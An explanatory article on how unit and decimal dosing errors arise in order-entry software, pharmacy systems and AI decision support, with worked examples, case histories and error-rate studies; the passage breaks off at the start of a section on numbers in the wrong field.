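# Dosing unit errors in clinical decision support and why physician review can miss them

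## How a dose is written and who checks it

A dosing unit error happens when a person or a piece of software records, calculates or reads a dose of medicine in the wrong unit, such as grams instead of milligrams, or milligrams per kilogram instead of milligrams. Clinical decision support is software that suggests, calculates or checks a clinical decision. Its output ranges from a default dose on a hospital's ordering screen to a paragraph of advice from a chatbot. A physician still has to sign the order, so in principle someone with medical training can catch a wrong suggestion before it reaches the patient. But the number can look normal even when the unit is wrong, so a physician might sign an order for a drug in grams that should have been in milligrams.

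The example throughout is an invented order for an unnamed drug. The drug comes in 500 mg tablets. The usual dose is one tablet, and the most a patient should take at once is 1,000 mg. The correct order is 500 mg by mouth twice a day, but the tool recommends 500 g.

Taken literally, the order would require 1,000 tablets per dose, and somebody would probably catch the mistake. The same error in a liquid or an infusion bag, or between micrograms and milligrams, may be less obvious. The order is invented because there is no known public case of a physician approving a grams-for-milligrams dose from a language model (an AI system that generates text from patterns learned in training and from any documents supplied to it). There are, however, documented cases of ordering templates that set the wrong unit and of language models that gave wrong doses.

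### The parts of a dose

In "500 mg by mouth twice a day", the number is 500, the unit is mg, the route is by mouth and the frequency is twice a day. Prescribers often leave out a fifth part, the basis, which is what the amount is counted against: each dose, each day or each kilogram of body weight. In an ordinary adult tablet order, everyone assumes the amount is for each dose. A child's order has to state the basis. For a 20 kg child, "30 mg/kg/day in three doses" means 600 mg a day, or 200 mg per dose, but a reader who overlooks "day" may calculate 600 mg for each dose.

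Cassidy, Boulos and colleagues (2023), in *E-prescribing and medication safety in community settings*, a review of 35 studies, list what a prescription must make clear: the right patient, medication, dose, duration and route. The unit is not listed separately because it is part of the dose. The review cites a 2018 analysis of medication errors that reached patients through community pharmacies in Nova Scotia. A wrong dose or frequency was the most common kind, at 27.4 percent, followed by a wrong strength or concentration at 20.2 percent and the wrong drug at 19.9 percent. These categories do not separate doses with a wrong unit from doses with a wrong number.

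A handful of units cover most orders.

| Unit | What it measures | How it relates to an amount of drug |
|---|---|---|
| g (gram) | Mass | 1 g is 1,000 mg |
| mg (milligram) | Mass | The usual unit for tablets |
| mcg (microgram) | Mass | 1,000 mcg is 1 mg |
| mL (milliliter) | Volume | Depends on the concentration: 5 mL of a 100 mg/mL liquid contains 500 mg |
| mEq (milliequivalent) | Quantity of ions, counted by their electric charge | Used for salts such as potassium chloride; the conversion to mg depends on the salt |
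| International units | Biological activity, compared with a reference standard | Used for heparin and vitamin D, among others; the conversion differs for each substance |
| mg/kg | Mass of drug for each kilogram of body weight | Needs the patient's weight: 10 mg/kg for a 50 kg patient is 500 mg |

Converting grams to milligrams, or milligrams to micrograms, means moving the decimal point three places and requires no knowledge of the drug or the patient. The other units in the table need one more fact, such as the concentration of the liquid or the weight of the child. If that fact is missing or wrong, correct arithmetic can still produce the wrong dose.

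### The path of an order

Most medication orders now begin in an order entry system, the software prescribers use to enter them. It is also called computerized provider order entry (CPOE) or e-prescribing, though Cassidy and colleagues use "e-prescribing" only for sending a prescription electronically from an authorized prescriber to a pharmacist. The physician entering the order sees the patient's chart, the order form and any recommendation from a decision-support tool. The physician is responsible for deciding whether this drug at this dose suits this patient, and knows what the order is for better than anyone who handles it later.

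In a pooled analysis of hospital studies cited by Cassidy and colleagues, 58 percent of medication errors occurred at the prescribing stage, with a range of 42 to 73 percent. Typing a prescription eliminates illegible handwriting, but the contents can still be wrong. Their review also cites work in which e-prescribing cut the risk of medication errors by 99 percent, a figure that is hard to reconcile with one of the studies it includes. Nanji and colleagues (2011) examined 3,850 prescriptions from outpatient computer systems in three American states and found errors in 452 of them, or 12 percent. About a third of the errors could have harmed the patient, although none of those was life-threatening. Only two of the 35 studies in the review were experiments, so the size of e-prescribing's benefit in community settings remains uncertain.

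The pharmacist sees the order next, as a line of text with the drug, number, unit, route and frequency. A hospital pharmacist can usually also look up the patient's weight and laboratory results, but a community pharmacist may have little more than the patient's age and a list of other medicines. The pharmacist should compare the dose with a reference, check for conflicts with the patient's other drugs and call the prescriber if something looks wrong. For the illustrative order, the reference gives a maximum single dose of 1,000 mg, so the pharmacist should stop the order for 500 g at this point. The pharmacist does not normally see the tool's recommendation or the question the physician asked it.

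A pharmacist, a technician or a machine then counts out the tablets or draws up the liquid. The intended order of 500 mg needs one tablet per dose, while an order for 500 g needs a thousand. That quantity is plainly absurd, but the same error might be less obvious with a powder or a concentrated liquid. New errors can also start at this step. Waikar (2025), in *An AI “Copilot” Can Reduce Prescription Errors That Put Patients at Risk*, quotes the Stanford pediatrician Daniel Tawfik on correct prescriptions that the pharmacy fills with a different medicine. Tawfik also mentions typing errors that replace micrograms with milligrams.

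In a hospital, the nurse who gives the drug compares the medication record with the labeled product and checks that the patient, drug, dose, route and time agree. Nurses should also question a dose that looks wrong even when the record and label match. Such a dose is easier to notice when it is a heap of tablets than when it is a bag of clear fluid whose label repeats the order. Patients who take a prescription at home have no nurse to make these checks.

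The patient sees the least information about the dose. A label may read "take one tablet twice a day", with no unit in the instruction, so a patient can be expected to notice little more than that the tablets look different from last month's or that there are far too many of them.

Software may have written that label too. Waikar describes MEDIC, a language model that researchers at Stanford and Amazon built to turn physicians' instructions into directions for patients. They trained it on data from Amazon Pharmacy, including 1,000 sets of directions with notes from pharmacy experts. Standard language models had made more errors at this task than the rule-based software pharmacies already used. But in a test in Amazon Pharmacy's own system, MEDIC cut near-misses by about 33 percent. Near-misses, which the researchers used as a proxy for errors, are mistakes that a pharmacist's audit should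 catch before the directions reach a patient. The physician's review can't catch MEDIC's errors, because the model writes the directions after the physician has signed.

### Four kinds of decision support

Decision support comes in several forms, which differ in how much of the dose the physician still has to produce.

When a drug has a default dose, the order form fills it in automatically. The physician picks the drug, finds 500 in one box and mg in the next, and can sign without entering anything else. Somebody chose that default earlier, perhaps while building a template for the whole hospital. If they chose the wrong unit, the error is repeated in every order that starts from the template.

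If the physician ordered the illustrative drug by weight, at 10 mg/kg, the software would multiply that by a patient weight of 50 kg and return 500 mg. The physician would see the result and perhaps the formula, but the dose would be right only if the weight was accurate and had been entered in kilograms rather than pounds.

With an alert, the physician enters a dose first and the software responds to it. The relevant alert here comes from a dose range check, which automatically compares an order with the lowest and highest acceptable dose for that drug and patient. An order for 500 g against a maximum of 1,000 mg should trigger one. The physician can dismiss a soft alert and continue, but cannot dismiss a hard stop alone. A plain alert warns about the dose without suggesting another. The physician may take the absence of an alert as a sign that the dose is fine, though it may only mean that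 nobody set a limit for that drug.

A physician using a language model types a question in ordinary words and gets back a few sentences that include a dose, often with reasons and references. The dose is plain text, so no drop-down menu restricts the unit, and there is no dose range check unless the developer has added one. The physician then copies the dose into the order, or other software drafts the order from it.

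Some of these tools look up information before they answer. In *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*, Bagla, Hanna and colleagues describe OpenEvidence, a tool marketed to American medical professionals that draws on medical journals and specialist societies through agreements with them. Dosing has also become a selling point. Wolters Kluwer's *AI-powered drug dosing requires trust, integration, and innovation* (2026) announces that the company's AI product provides dosing answers based on content from its drug reference, Lexidrug.

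### How many physicians ask AI about medicines

No large survey or usage study discussed here gives a separate figure for dosing questions. The closest figures come from usage records, which don't rely on anyone's memory. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes federally funded research published in *JAMA* in October 2026. It covers about 950,000 American physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners, who sent OpenEvidence 270 million queries between January 2024 and June 2026. Monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265 over that period. Of the queries, 51.9 percent were about clinical decisions, particularly treatment and management, and 13.9 percent were about diagnosis.

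Yesil (2026), in *950,000 Clinicians Rely on AI for Treatment Decisions*, a summary of the same research, reports that 33.1 percent of queries concerned treatment and management and that 556,200 of the users were physicians. Many of those queries presumably involved drugs, but the category is wider than medication, and the data cover only one product. The researchers also could not tell whether the answers were correct.

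Yesil also reports a finding that may matter more for unit errors. The share of physicians' searches that were about something outside their own specialty ranged from 35 percent for oncologists to 88 percent for emergency physicians. A physician who prescribes a drug every day knows roughly what its dose looks like, but one who has just looked it up may have nothing to compare the answer with.

Surveys by organizations that do not sell AI tools show that AI use is common among physicians, but they include little about medicines. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72 percent of physicians used AI for at least one task in their practice. The headline figure of 81 percent includes another 9 percent who were unsure which AI uses their practice offered. The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39 percent,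 and none of the uses with published figures was specifically about medication. In Britain, the Royal College of Physicians found in June 2025 that 69 percent of 305 respondents used their personal access to ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot for clinical questions. That probably overstates use among physicians in general, since 30 percent of the 571 people who answered a broader question in the same survey never used AI in clinical practice.

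Smaller studies give more direct evidence about prescribing. At one Atlanta hospital, Bagla and colleagues found that 36 of 54 clinicians used AI in their work and that 31 of those 36 used it to decide on management or treatment, mostly in fewer than a quarter of encounters. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a qualitative study of trainee general practitioners in Germany, lists dosing among the common uses, but a qualitative study cannot supply a percentage. Wolters Kluwer reports that 41 percent of physicians use AI to check diagnoses or drug interactions, but this figure comes from a vendor and combines two quite different activities.

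### Automation bias

Automation bias is relying on a computer's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. It can lead to a commission error, in which a person follows a wrong suggestion or alert, such as when a physician signs for 500 g because the tool recommended it. It can also lead to an omission error, in which a person misses a problem because the computer did not flag it, such as when a physician types "g" by accident, sees no warning and signs. One order can involve both errors if a language model supplies the wrong unit and the order entry system then accepts it without an alert.

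## The kinds of unit error and how large each one is

The size of a unit error is the dose the patient would receive divided by the dose the physician intended. In the illustrative order, 500 g divided by 500 mg gives a factor of 1,000. A factor above 1 means an overdose, and a factor below 1 means an underdose. Every mistake in the table can also happen in reverse, which inverts the factor, so writing milligrams as micrograms gives a thousandth of the intended dose.

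| Kind of error | Factor | Worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped metric prefix | 1,000 for each step between g, mg and mcg | 500 mg becomes 500 g: 1,000 times the dose |
| Failed conversion | 10 for each decimal place the conversion is off | 500 mg is 0.5 g, but the order has 5 g: 10 times |
| Mass read as volume | The concentration in mg/mL | 500 mg of a 100 mg/mL liquid is 5 mL, but the patient gets 500 mL: 100 times |
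| Total dose read as dose per kilogram | The patient's weight in kg | 500 mg becomes 500 mg/kg for a 50 kg patient, or 25,000 mg: 50 times |
| Daily total read as single dose | The number of doses a day | 1,000 mg a day in two doses becomes 1,000 mg per dose: 2 times |
| Pounds read as kilograms | 2.2 | At 10 mg/kg, a patient of 110 lb (50 kg) gets 1,100 mg instead of 500 mg: 2.2 times |
| mEq confused with mg | The mass of 1 mEq in mg, which depends on the salt | 20 mEq of potassium chloride is about 1,490 mg, but the order has 20 mg: about 1/75 |

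### Prefixes and conversions

A prefix error changes the unit but not the number, as when someone picks g instead of mg from a menu or misreads a handwritten unit. Kaushal (2003), in *Medication Overdose*, warns that readers can mistake "µg" for "mg" and advises prescribers to write "mcg". Swapped prefixes have also caused zinc overdoses in parenteral nutrition, in which a patient is fed an individually prepared mixture through a vein.

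In a failed conversion, the unit is a reasonable choice but the number doesn't match it. For example, 500 mg should be converted to 0.5 g. Moving the decimal point two places instead of three gives 5 g, and moving it one place gives 50 g. A physician who changes the unit without moving the decimal point writes 500 g, an error of the same order of magnitude as a prefix error.

This arithmetic is simple, but people get it wrong. In *Where do nursing students make mistakes when calculating drug doses*, 84 percent of second-year students knew how grams relate to milligrams, but only 52.2 percent knew how micrograms relate to milligrams. In exercises about an adult patient, 40.6 percent made a conversion mistake. Two students thought "mcg" meant microdrops, and one gave a dose of a millionth of a milligram without questioning it. These were students doing exercises, so the percentages are weak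 evidence of how often qualified staff make the same mistakes.

### Errors that depend on the product or the patient

When someone reads a mass as a volume, the size of the error depends on the liquid's concentration. *More 10x Dose Errors in Pediatrics* (2021), from Patient Safety Solutions' weekly column, gives the example of an order for 10 mg from a vial containing 10 mg/mL. A nurse who draws up 10 mL has 100 mg in the syringe, ten times the ordered dose. The same mistake would give the correct dose from a 1 mg/mL vial and half the dose from a 0.5 mg/mL vial. Someone who mostly handles 1 mg/mL products could confuse the two units for months and not find out until they used a stronger product.

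The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has received reports of similar confusion over compounded semaglutide, a pharmacy-mixed version of the diabetes and weight-loss drug. Patients often draw it from a vial with an insulin syringe marked in "units", with 100 units to the milliliter. These units measure volume and are not international units. One prescriber intended 0.25 mg, which was 5 units of that product, but prescribed 25 units, five times the dose. The FDA does not explain the error. The product must have contained 5 mg/mL, and 25 units is 0.25 mL, so reading milligrams as milliliters would produce this error.

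Confusing a total dose with a dose per kilogram causes a larger error in heavier patients. If a total dose is entered as a dose per kilogram, a 3 kg newborn gets 3 times the intended dose and an 80 kg adult gets 80 times. This mistake led to the Septra overdose, in which a teenager at a San Francisco hospital received 38½ antibiotic tablets instead of one. The reverse mistake causes an underdose. A 50 kg patient who gets 10 mg in total instead of 10 mg/kg receives a fiftieth of the intended dose.

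Confusing a daily total with a single dose usually produces a smaller error, but it can still be dangerous. Kaushal describes a 15-year-old boy whose order for phenytoin, an antiseizure drug, was written in "mg/kg/d". The resident did not specify whether "d" meant day or dose, and the boy received about three times the right amount. His blood level reached 98, against a therapeutic range of 10 to 20, but he recovered.

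The total dose for a course of treatment can also be mistaken for a daily dose. Kaushal also recounts the 1994 death of Betsy Lehman, a health columnist at the *Boston Globe*, after a fourfold overdose of the cancer drug cyclophosphamide. Her physician had ordered 4 g per square meter of body surface over four days, intending 1 g per square meter each day, but staff read the order as 4 g per square meter each day.

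A cardiologist may also have written a daily total as a single dose in a lawsuit described in *Physician and Pharmacist Liability*. The cardiologist prescribed 1,200 mg of amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug, three times a day for an 82-year-old man. A typical dose is 400 mg three times a day, which adds up to 1,200 mg, but this arithmetic is the only basis for the guess. The pharmacist did not notice the error. The man had a stroke four hours after the first dose and died of complications 18 months later, and a jury awarded $1 million.

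Staff can confuse pounds with kilograms when they record a patient's weight, before anyone has chosen a drug. *A Weighty Mistake* (Bokser, 2013) describes a 17-month-old girl who weighed 25 lb (11.3 kg) but whose weight a triage nurse entered as 25 kg. The physicians then prescribed 225 mg of the antibiotic clindamycin three times a day. The girl's mother, a medical student, noticed the weight on the discharge papers, and the hospital reduced the dose to 113 mg. The girl had only mild diarrhea after four of the larger doses. The software had multiplied correctly, and it would have repeated the error in every later order that used her recorded weight.

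The mass of one milliequivalent of a salt is the mass of one millimole (a fixed number of the salt's chemical units) divided by the number of positive charges in each unit. A millimole of potassium chloride weighs about 74.6 mg and potassium carries one charge, so a milliequivalent also weighs about 74.6 mg. A milliequivalent of sodium chloride weighs about 58.4 mg. The phrase "milligrams of potassium" is ambiguous because it can refer to the whole salt or only to the potassium in it. A 20 mEq dose of potassium chloride weighs about 1,490 mg but contains only about 780 mg of potassium.

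### Decimal-point errors

A decimal-point error changes the number but not the unit. If the right dose is 500 mg, an order for 5,000 mg and an order for 5 g are the same tenfold overdose, but the first could come from an extra zero and the second from a failed conversion. A report that records only a "tenfold overdose" therefore doesn't show whether anyone confused the units. The cause matters for prevention because removing grams from a drug's unit menu would not prevent an extra zero.

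The death of two-year-old De'Markus Page in March 2024 appears to have involved a decimal-point error. He had dangerously low potassium when he arrived at UF Health Shands Children's Hospital in Florida. His mother sued the hospital on November 6, 2025 (Bolado, 2025, *Family Sues UF Hospital Over Toddler's Potassium Overdose*). According to the lawsuit, a doctor intended to order 1.5 millimoles (mmol) of potassium phosphate but entered 15 mmol twice daily (The Independent, *Family claims their toddler died after hospital staff misread medication*). De'Markus weighed 21 lb and had received 1.5 mmol the day before (Mainstreet Daily News, *Mother files wrongful death suit after toddler overdose at UF Health*).

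The family alleges that the hospital's system flagged the dose but that pharmacists and supervising clinicians failed to stop it. De'Markus received the second dose at 8:28 p.m. on March 3 and was in cardiac arrest by 9:02 p.m. He died on March 18. These are allegations, not court findings, and UF Health declined to comment on the litigation. If they are accurate, the dose had the wrong number but the correct unit throughout.

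Extra digits can appear in other ways. Patient Safety Solutions' *10x Dose Errors in Pediatrics* (2012) describes a reader who takes "propranolol10mg" for 110 mg because the final "l" looks like a 1, and a pump key that registers 88 instead of 8. The column's 2021 installment mentions that after a Windows upgrade in Australian hospitals, the computer system duplicated the last digit of doses, turning 17 mg into 177 mg. Some errors fall between the two categories, as when someone reads "10U" of insulin as 100 by mistaking a badly written unit for a zero.

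### When a wrong dose looks possible

The physical quantity of a drug can expose a unit error even if nobody checks a reference. For tablets, that quantity is the ordered dose divided by the strength of one tablet. With 500 mg tablets, the illustrative order for 500 g would need 1,000 tablets, while an order for 5 g would need ten.

A tenfold error is more likely than a thousandfold one to reach the patient because it is less obviously wrong. No one would mistake 1,000 tablets for a normal dose. Ten would be odd, but they fit in a small cup, and some treatments do involve a handful of tablets. A tenfold error also looks less suspicious in the written order. In The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Fatal mistakes*, the pediatric pharmacologist Daniel Hawcutt notes that clinicians know the usual adult dose of paracetamol (acetaminophen) is 1 g. A dose of 5 g doesn't look far from that, although it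 is five times the maximum for the illustrative drug.

At a concentration of 100 mg/mL, the correct dose of 500 mg is 5 mL. The tenfold overdose of 5 g is 50 mL, which fits in a large syringe or a small infusion bag. The thousandfold overdose of 500 g would be 5 liters, so the volume would still reveal the error.

The amount of drug needed for a thousandfold overdose might not reveal the error if the drug is potent. A thousand times 50 mcg is 50 mg, a tenth of the drug in a 500 mg tablet. If a pharmacist prepares the infusion from powder or a concentrated stock and fills the bag to 100 mL, the overdose can look identical to the correct dose. If the drug comes only in 50 mcg ampoules, someone would have to open 1,000 of them. A drug's potency therefore makes the error hard to see only when staff also have a concentrated source of the drug.

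Compounded mixtures are particularly hard to check by eye because the patient's nurse sees only the finished bag. *Voluntary Neonatal Medication Incident Reporting* (Nundeekasen, McIntosh and colleagues, 2024) describes a premature baby in Canberra whose parenteral nutrition contained 20 percent sodium chloride solution instead of 0.9 percent. It was about 22 times as strong as the correct solution, and the baby's blood sodium rose from 133 to 160. The error was in the concentration rather than the units, but a clear salt solution looks much the same at either strength.

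Even with a single ingredient, a tenfold overdose can look ordinary. University of Florida's *Vanderbilt Case* (2022) describes Sebastian Ferrero, a three-year-old who needed an infusion of 5.75 g of arginine, an amino acid, for a growth hormone study. The pharmacy sent two bottles containing 60 g in total. Some patients injected 50 units of semaglutide instead of 5, and the FDA notes that both amounts fit in the same 1 mL syringe.

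The check is even weaker for children's doses. Kaushal notes that children's liquid doses are often so small that a tenfold error, such as 1 mL instead of 0.1 mL, may not look suspicious. The Pharmaceutical Journal adds that pediatric staff may treat both a 5 kg newborn and a 50 kg adolescent, so a dose ten times too large for one patient can be right for another. Hawcutt says staff therefore lack the intuitive sense of a normal dose that they would have with adults.

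The Pharmaceutical Journal and Patient Safety Solutions describe a four-year-old in England who should have received 1,500 units of dalteparin, a drug that prevents clotting, twice a day. A junior doctor entered 15,000 units, and the child received that dose five times over three days. At the intended 100 units/kg, 15,000 units would be the correct dose for a 150 kg person.

Underdoses are even harder to notice. If the illustrative order became 500 mcg, the pharmacist would have to supply a thousandth of a tablet and would presumably call the physician. But an infusion bag of the usual size could contain a thousandth of the intended dose, leaving the patient effectively untreated. The physician might blame the disease or conclude that the drug doesn't work. Patient Safety Solutions reports that almost 30 percent of the tenfold errors in a study at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children would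 have caused significant underdosing, especially of antimicrobials. The true share may be higher, since an ineffective dose is easier to overlook than a toxic one.

### How often unit errors happen

No study discussed here gives a rate for orders in the wrong unit. The closest evidence covers tenfold errors from any cause, or dose errors of any size. Tse and Tuthill (2020), in *Incidence of paediatric 10-fold medication errors in Wales*, asked pediatricians and hospital pharmacists in Wales to report tenfold errors every month. Two other studies measured dose errors relative to the number of orders: Al-Jeraisy, Alanazi and Abolfotouh (2011), in *Medication prescribing errors in a pediatric inpatient tertiary care setting*, and *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*. The table compares them with the Toronto and Canberra studies.

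| Study | Setting | How errors came to light | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tse and Tuthill | Children under 16 in Wales, two years | Monthly reports from pediatricians and pharmacists | 50 errors of at least tenfold in either direction; at least 1 per 3,797 admissions |
| Toronto study, as described by Patient Safety Solutions | One children's hospital, five years | Voluntary incident reports | 252 tenfold errors; 0.062 per 100 patient days |
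| Nundeekasen and colleagues | One neonatal service in Canberra, 12 years | Voluntary incident reports | 101 wrong doses among 583 medication incidents; no rate per order |
| Al-Jeraisy and colleagues | Children's wards and intensive care in Riyadh, five weeks | Inspection of 2,380 orders and patients' files | 22.1 dose errors per 100 orders |
| *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system* | Pediatric orders before and after electronic prescribing | Researchers' count of prescribing errors | 6.68 dose errors per 100 orders on paper, 7.70 in the first 70 days of electronic prescribing and 6.01 after a year |

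These figures measure different things. The Riyadh total includes 186 orders with no dose and 12 with an undecided dose. The remaining 249 overdoses and 79 underdoses come to about 14 per 100 orders, and most of them may have been far smaller than tenfold errors. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and medicine, concluded that error rates depend heavily on how researchers detect the errors, and noted that some studies count errors per order or dose while others count them per admission or patient day.

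The Welsh study gives the best indication of how rare the largest errors are, at least among those that staff recognize. Of the 50 errors in the study, 20 reached the child. Five of those children suffered temporary harm, and all recovered. Tse told The Pharmaceutical Journal that the results imply about 250 cases a year reaching children across the United Kingdom. The causes included unit mix-ups, mistaken adjustments for weight, wrong conversions between concentrations and misplaced decimal points, but the journal's account gives no count for each.

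All ten errors in Wales that reached a child by mouth or feeding tube involved liquids. That fits the idea that large errors are easier to see with tablets. However, young children take many of their medicines as liquids, and we can't tell how much the form of the drug mattered without knowing how many doses of each form they received.

Bokser cites 479 reports from 2004 to 2008 of errors in obtaining or recording a patient's weight. In 322 of them (67.2 percent), the error reached the patient. Bokser says confusing pounds with kilograms is the most common error involving weight, but the 479 reports also include other mistakes. They don't include the number of patients staff weighed correctly, so they don't give a rate for confusing the two units.

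### Why incident reports cannot give a rate

Incident reports capture too few errors to be used to calculate an error rate. Li, Badgery-Parker and colleagues (2024), in *Paediatric medication incident reporting*, audited charts at two Australian children's hospitals and found 11,302 clinical prescribing errors. Only 36, or 3.2 per 1,000, had an incident report. Staff had detected 26.1 percent of the 2,224 potentially serious errors but reported only 25. The researchers also watched nurses give medicines and saw 2,883 clinical errors, none of which appeared in the reporting system.

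Many errors go unreported because nobody notices them. In a simulation study described by The Pharmaceutical Journal, doctors and nurses wore cameras while handling mock pediatric emergencies. They later identified only 2 of the 52 medication errors they had made. Other errors are noticed, but staff don't regard them as reportable. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), found that staff often did not consider an event to be harm or said that recording it was not standard practice.

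Scaling up the reports would not reliably correct for this. If 3.2 in every 1,000 errors led to a report, the 252 tenfold errors reported in Toronto would imply almost 79,000. But the 3.2 comes from prescribing errors of every size at other hospitals, and staff are probably more likely to notice and report a tenfold error than a small one. The reporting rate also varies too much for a standard multiplier. Macquarie University's *Study medication error reporting not indicative of patient safety*, about two Sydney hospitals, reports no relationship between the number of reported incidents and the actual error rate. A hospital with many reports may simply have staff who are better at finding errors or more willing to report them.

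Even if every error were reported, researchers could not calculate how often physicians order grams when they mean milligrams. They would need the total number of orders in which that error was possible, and incident reports leave out the correct orders. They would also have to record the intended and entered units separately, because "wrong dose" can mean a swapped prefix, a misplaced decimal point or a poor clinical choice.

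## How order-entry software creates and carries wrong units

A prescriber writing on paper can forget the unit, and someone then has to ask what the number means. Order entry software usually fills in a unit or requires the prescriber to choose one, so an order with the wrong unit looks as complete as a correct one.

Some of the best-documented examples involve parenteral nutrition. According to Pharmacy Purchasing & Products' *Safe Parenteral Nutrition Prescribing and Order Review* (2017), a single mixture can contain more than 40 ingredients. Prescribers order them in several units. The order may then pass through the hospital's ordering system, the pharmacy's software and an automated compounding machine, which mixes the ingredients in a bag. In the four cases below, the wrong unit entered the order at different points along that path.

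| Case | Intended order | What someone entered | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zinc, 2006 | 330 mcg per 100 mL | 330 mg | 1,000 times |
| Sodium, reported in 2011 | 14.7 mEq of sodium and 982 mg of calcium | 982 mEq of sodium | About 67 times |
| Most nutrients, reported in 2012 | Amounts per kilogram for a 72 kg boy | The same numbers as daily totals | 1/72 |
| Zinc, 2019 | 700 mcg | 700 mg | 1,000 times |

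### Default units

Defaults save time, but prescribers may leave one in place when it doesn't suit the patient. For *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers*, Alshahrani, Marriott and Cox (2020) interviewed 23 doctors, nurses and pharmacists who prescribed at a large hospital in the English West Midlands. One senior doctor described a patient who took a 10 mg tablet of baclofen, a muscle relaxant, once a day. The patient had trouble swallowing, so the team switched to a liquid. The software then changed the dose to its default for the liquid, 5 mg three times a day, which raised the daily total from 10 mg to 15 mg.

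A junior doctor at the same hospital said that when a confused patient remembers taking bisoprolol, a heart drug, but not the dose, doctors who can't see the patient's earlier records "just go with the default". The default is then the only dose the doctor sees, so it works as a recommendation even if whoever set it up only meant to save typing.

A wrong default is worse when the prescriber can't change it. The Pew Charitable Trusts, an American research and policy organization, describes a record system that automatically marked a four-month-old as older than six months and generated a vaccination schedule for that age. Clinicians noticed the mistake and did not give the wrong vaccines, but they could not uncheck the age box or edit the schedule, so the error stayed in the record.

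Murphy (2020), *Top 10 medication errors and hazards, according to medication safety group*, gives the fullest account of the 2019 zinc case, based on a list from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American medication-safety nonprofit. A physician was ordering parenteral nutrition for a two-year-old who needed 700 mcg of zinc. The hospital's pediatric template used mg for zinc by default, and the physician prescribed 700 mg. No warning appeared. The template's builder had also locked the unit, so the physician could not have changed it to mcg even if they had noticed the problem.

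Murphy does not say what the physician typed, but it was presumably 700, meaning micrograms. If the box accepted decimals, the physician could have ordered the right dose by typing 0.7. The template therefore required physicians to convert micrograms to milligrams, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that it prompted them to do so. It is also unclear why the template had not caused errors in earlier zinc orders. Perhaps it was new, or other physicians had noticed the unit and converted the dose.

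The order then went to a compounding pharmacy, which prepares the mixtures. A pharmacist there thought the zinc dose looked too large and contacted the hospital's pharmacist, and they corrected the order before the child received any of the mixture. The compounding pharmacist caught the error by knowing roughly how much zinc a small child should get and being willing to question an order that a physician had already approved.

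### Drop-down lists

When the software offers a list of units, the prescriber has to choose one, which at least gives them a reason to look at it, but they can easily click the wrong line. Of the 23 prescribers Alshahrani and colleagues interviewed, 18 mentioned errors from picking the wrong item in a drop-down list. They mostly described choosing a drug just above or below the right one, and thought imprecise touch screens made this more likely. The same mistake could easily happen with units, since mcg and mg may be next to each other in a menu.

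One junior doctor contrasted choosing from a list with handwriting, where "you know what you're writing". A doctor has to form the letters to write "mcg" by hand, but can click "mg" by mistake while still thinking of micrograms. Handwriting has its own problems, such as readers mistaking "µg" for "mg". The interviews suggest that most of these prescribers had the problem of picking the wrong line in mind, but they can't show how often it happens.

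The same paper cites an electronic prescription for diamorphine, a strong opioid, at 70 times the required dose after someone selected the wrong item from a drop-down menu. The paper doesn't identify the item, but a swapped metric prefix alone would not explain a factor of 70.

Drug Topics' *Infant death leads to changes at Las Vegas hospital* (2007) describes the death of Alyssa Shinn, a premature baby at Summerlin Hospital Medical Center. Her neonatologist had ordered zinc at 330 mcg per 100 mL of her parenteral nutrition, but the pharmacist entering the order selected the wrong unit, making it 330 mg. Neither the pharmacy's software nor the compounding machine blocked the dose, and two other pharmacists and several nurses failed to catch it. Alyssa died on November 9, 2006, at three weeks old.

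Drug Topics calls the error a miscalculation, but the pharmacist told Nevada's pharmacy board that she had selected the wrong unit. The number matched the neonatologist's order. The board fined each of the three pharmacists $2,500 and the hospital $10,000, the most it could impose. The hospital hired a pediatric pharmacist and changed its policy on parenteral nutrition orders.

The neonatologist's order was correct. The wrong unit entered the record later, when someone else typed the order into another system, so a more careful review before signing could not have prevented this death.

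### Systems that use different units

The pharmacist in Las Vegas also testified that the hospital's parenteral nutrition orders, particularly those from the neonatal intensive care unit, gave quantities per volume of fluid rather than per kilogram of body weight. Converting between the two requires the baby's weight and the volume of fluid the baby will receive. A lawyer for Alyssa's parents criticized the hospital for not requiring every order in the same form. It is hard to know how much the format contributed to the error, since a pharmacist can choose mg instead of mcg in any format, but the conversion gave the pharmacist more to work out while entering the order.

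In the 2012 case, described in Pharmacy Purchasing & Products, a physician ordered parenteral nutrition for a 16-year-old boy who weighed 72 kg. The physician used a pediatric template meant for patients of 40 kg or less, which listed most ingredients in amounts per kilogram. The pharmacy's software also used amounts per kilogram for patients up to 40 kg, but it used daily totals for anyone heavier, so someone had to multiply each of the physician's per-kilogram amounts by 72.

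A pharmacist still in training did that job. The trainee opened the correct form for a patient over 40 kg but copied the numbers without multiplying them by the patient's weight, and the compounding machine made the mixture as entered. For example, an ingredient ordered at 1 g/kg should have come to 72 g a day but would have gone into the bag as 1 g.

A second pharmacist checked the finished bag and missed both the wrong units and the very low totals on the label. The boy's nurse compared the label with the physician's order and missed them too. The numbers presumably matched and only the words "per kg" and "per day" differed, which would make the nurse's mistake easier to understand. He received almost the whole bag before anyone found the error the next day.

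An analysis of the bag found 138 milliosmoles of dissolved particles per liter, about half the concentration of blood. Very dilute fluid can damage blood cells, but the boy had no ill effects. His case is the reverse of the Septra overdose.

A unit mismatch can also arise between a person and a single program. In another case described by The Pew Charitable Trusts, a clinician typed a child's weight in pounds into a record system set up for kilograms. The child later received twice the right dose of acetaminophen.

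Copying orders between systems may cause more errors in parenteral nutrition than writing them does. Patient Safety Solutions' *Parenteral Nutrition Safety Issues* (2020) cites a 2009 study at a large university hospital that found 15.6 errors for every 1,000 prescriptions. Transcription accounted for 39 percent of the errors and prescribing for only 1 percent. The rest arose mainly while staff prepared the mixture or gave it to the patient. These figures cover errors of every kind, and later systems may require less copying. Still, they suggest that a correct order on the physician's screen does not ensure that the bag's contents will be correct.

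### Numbers in the wrong field

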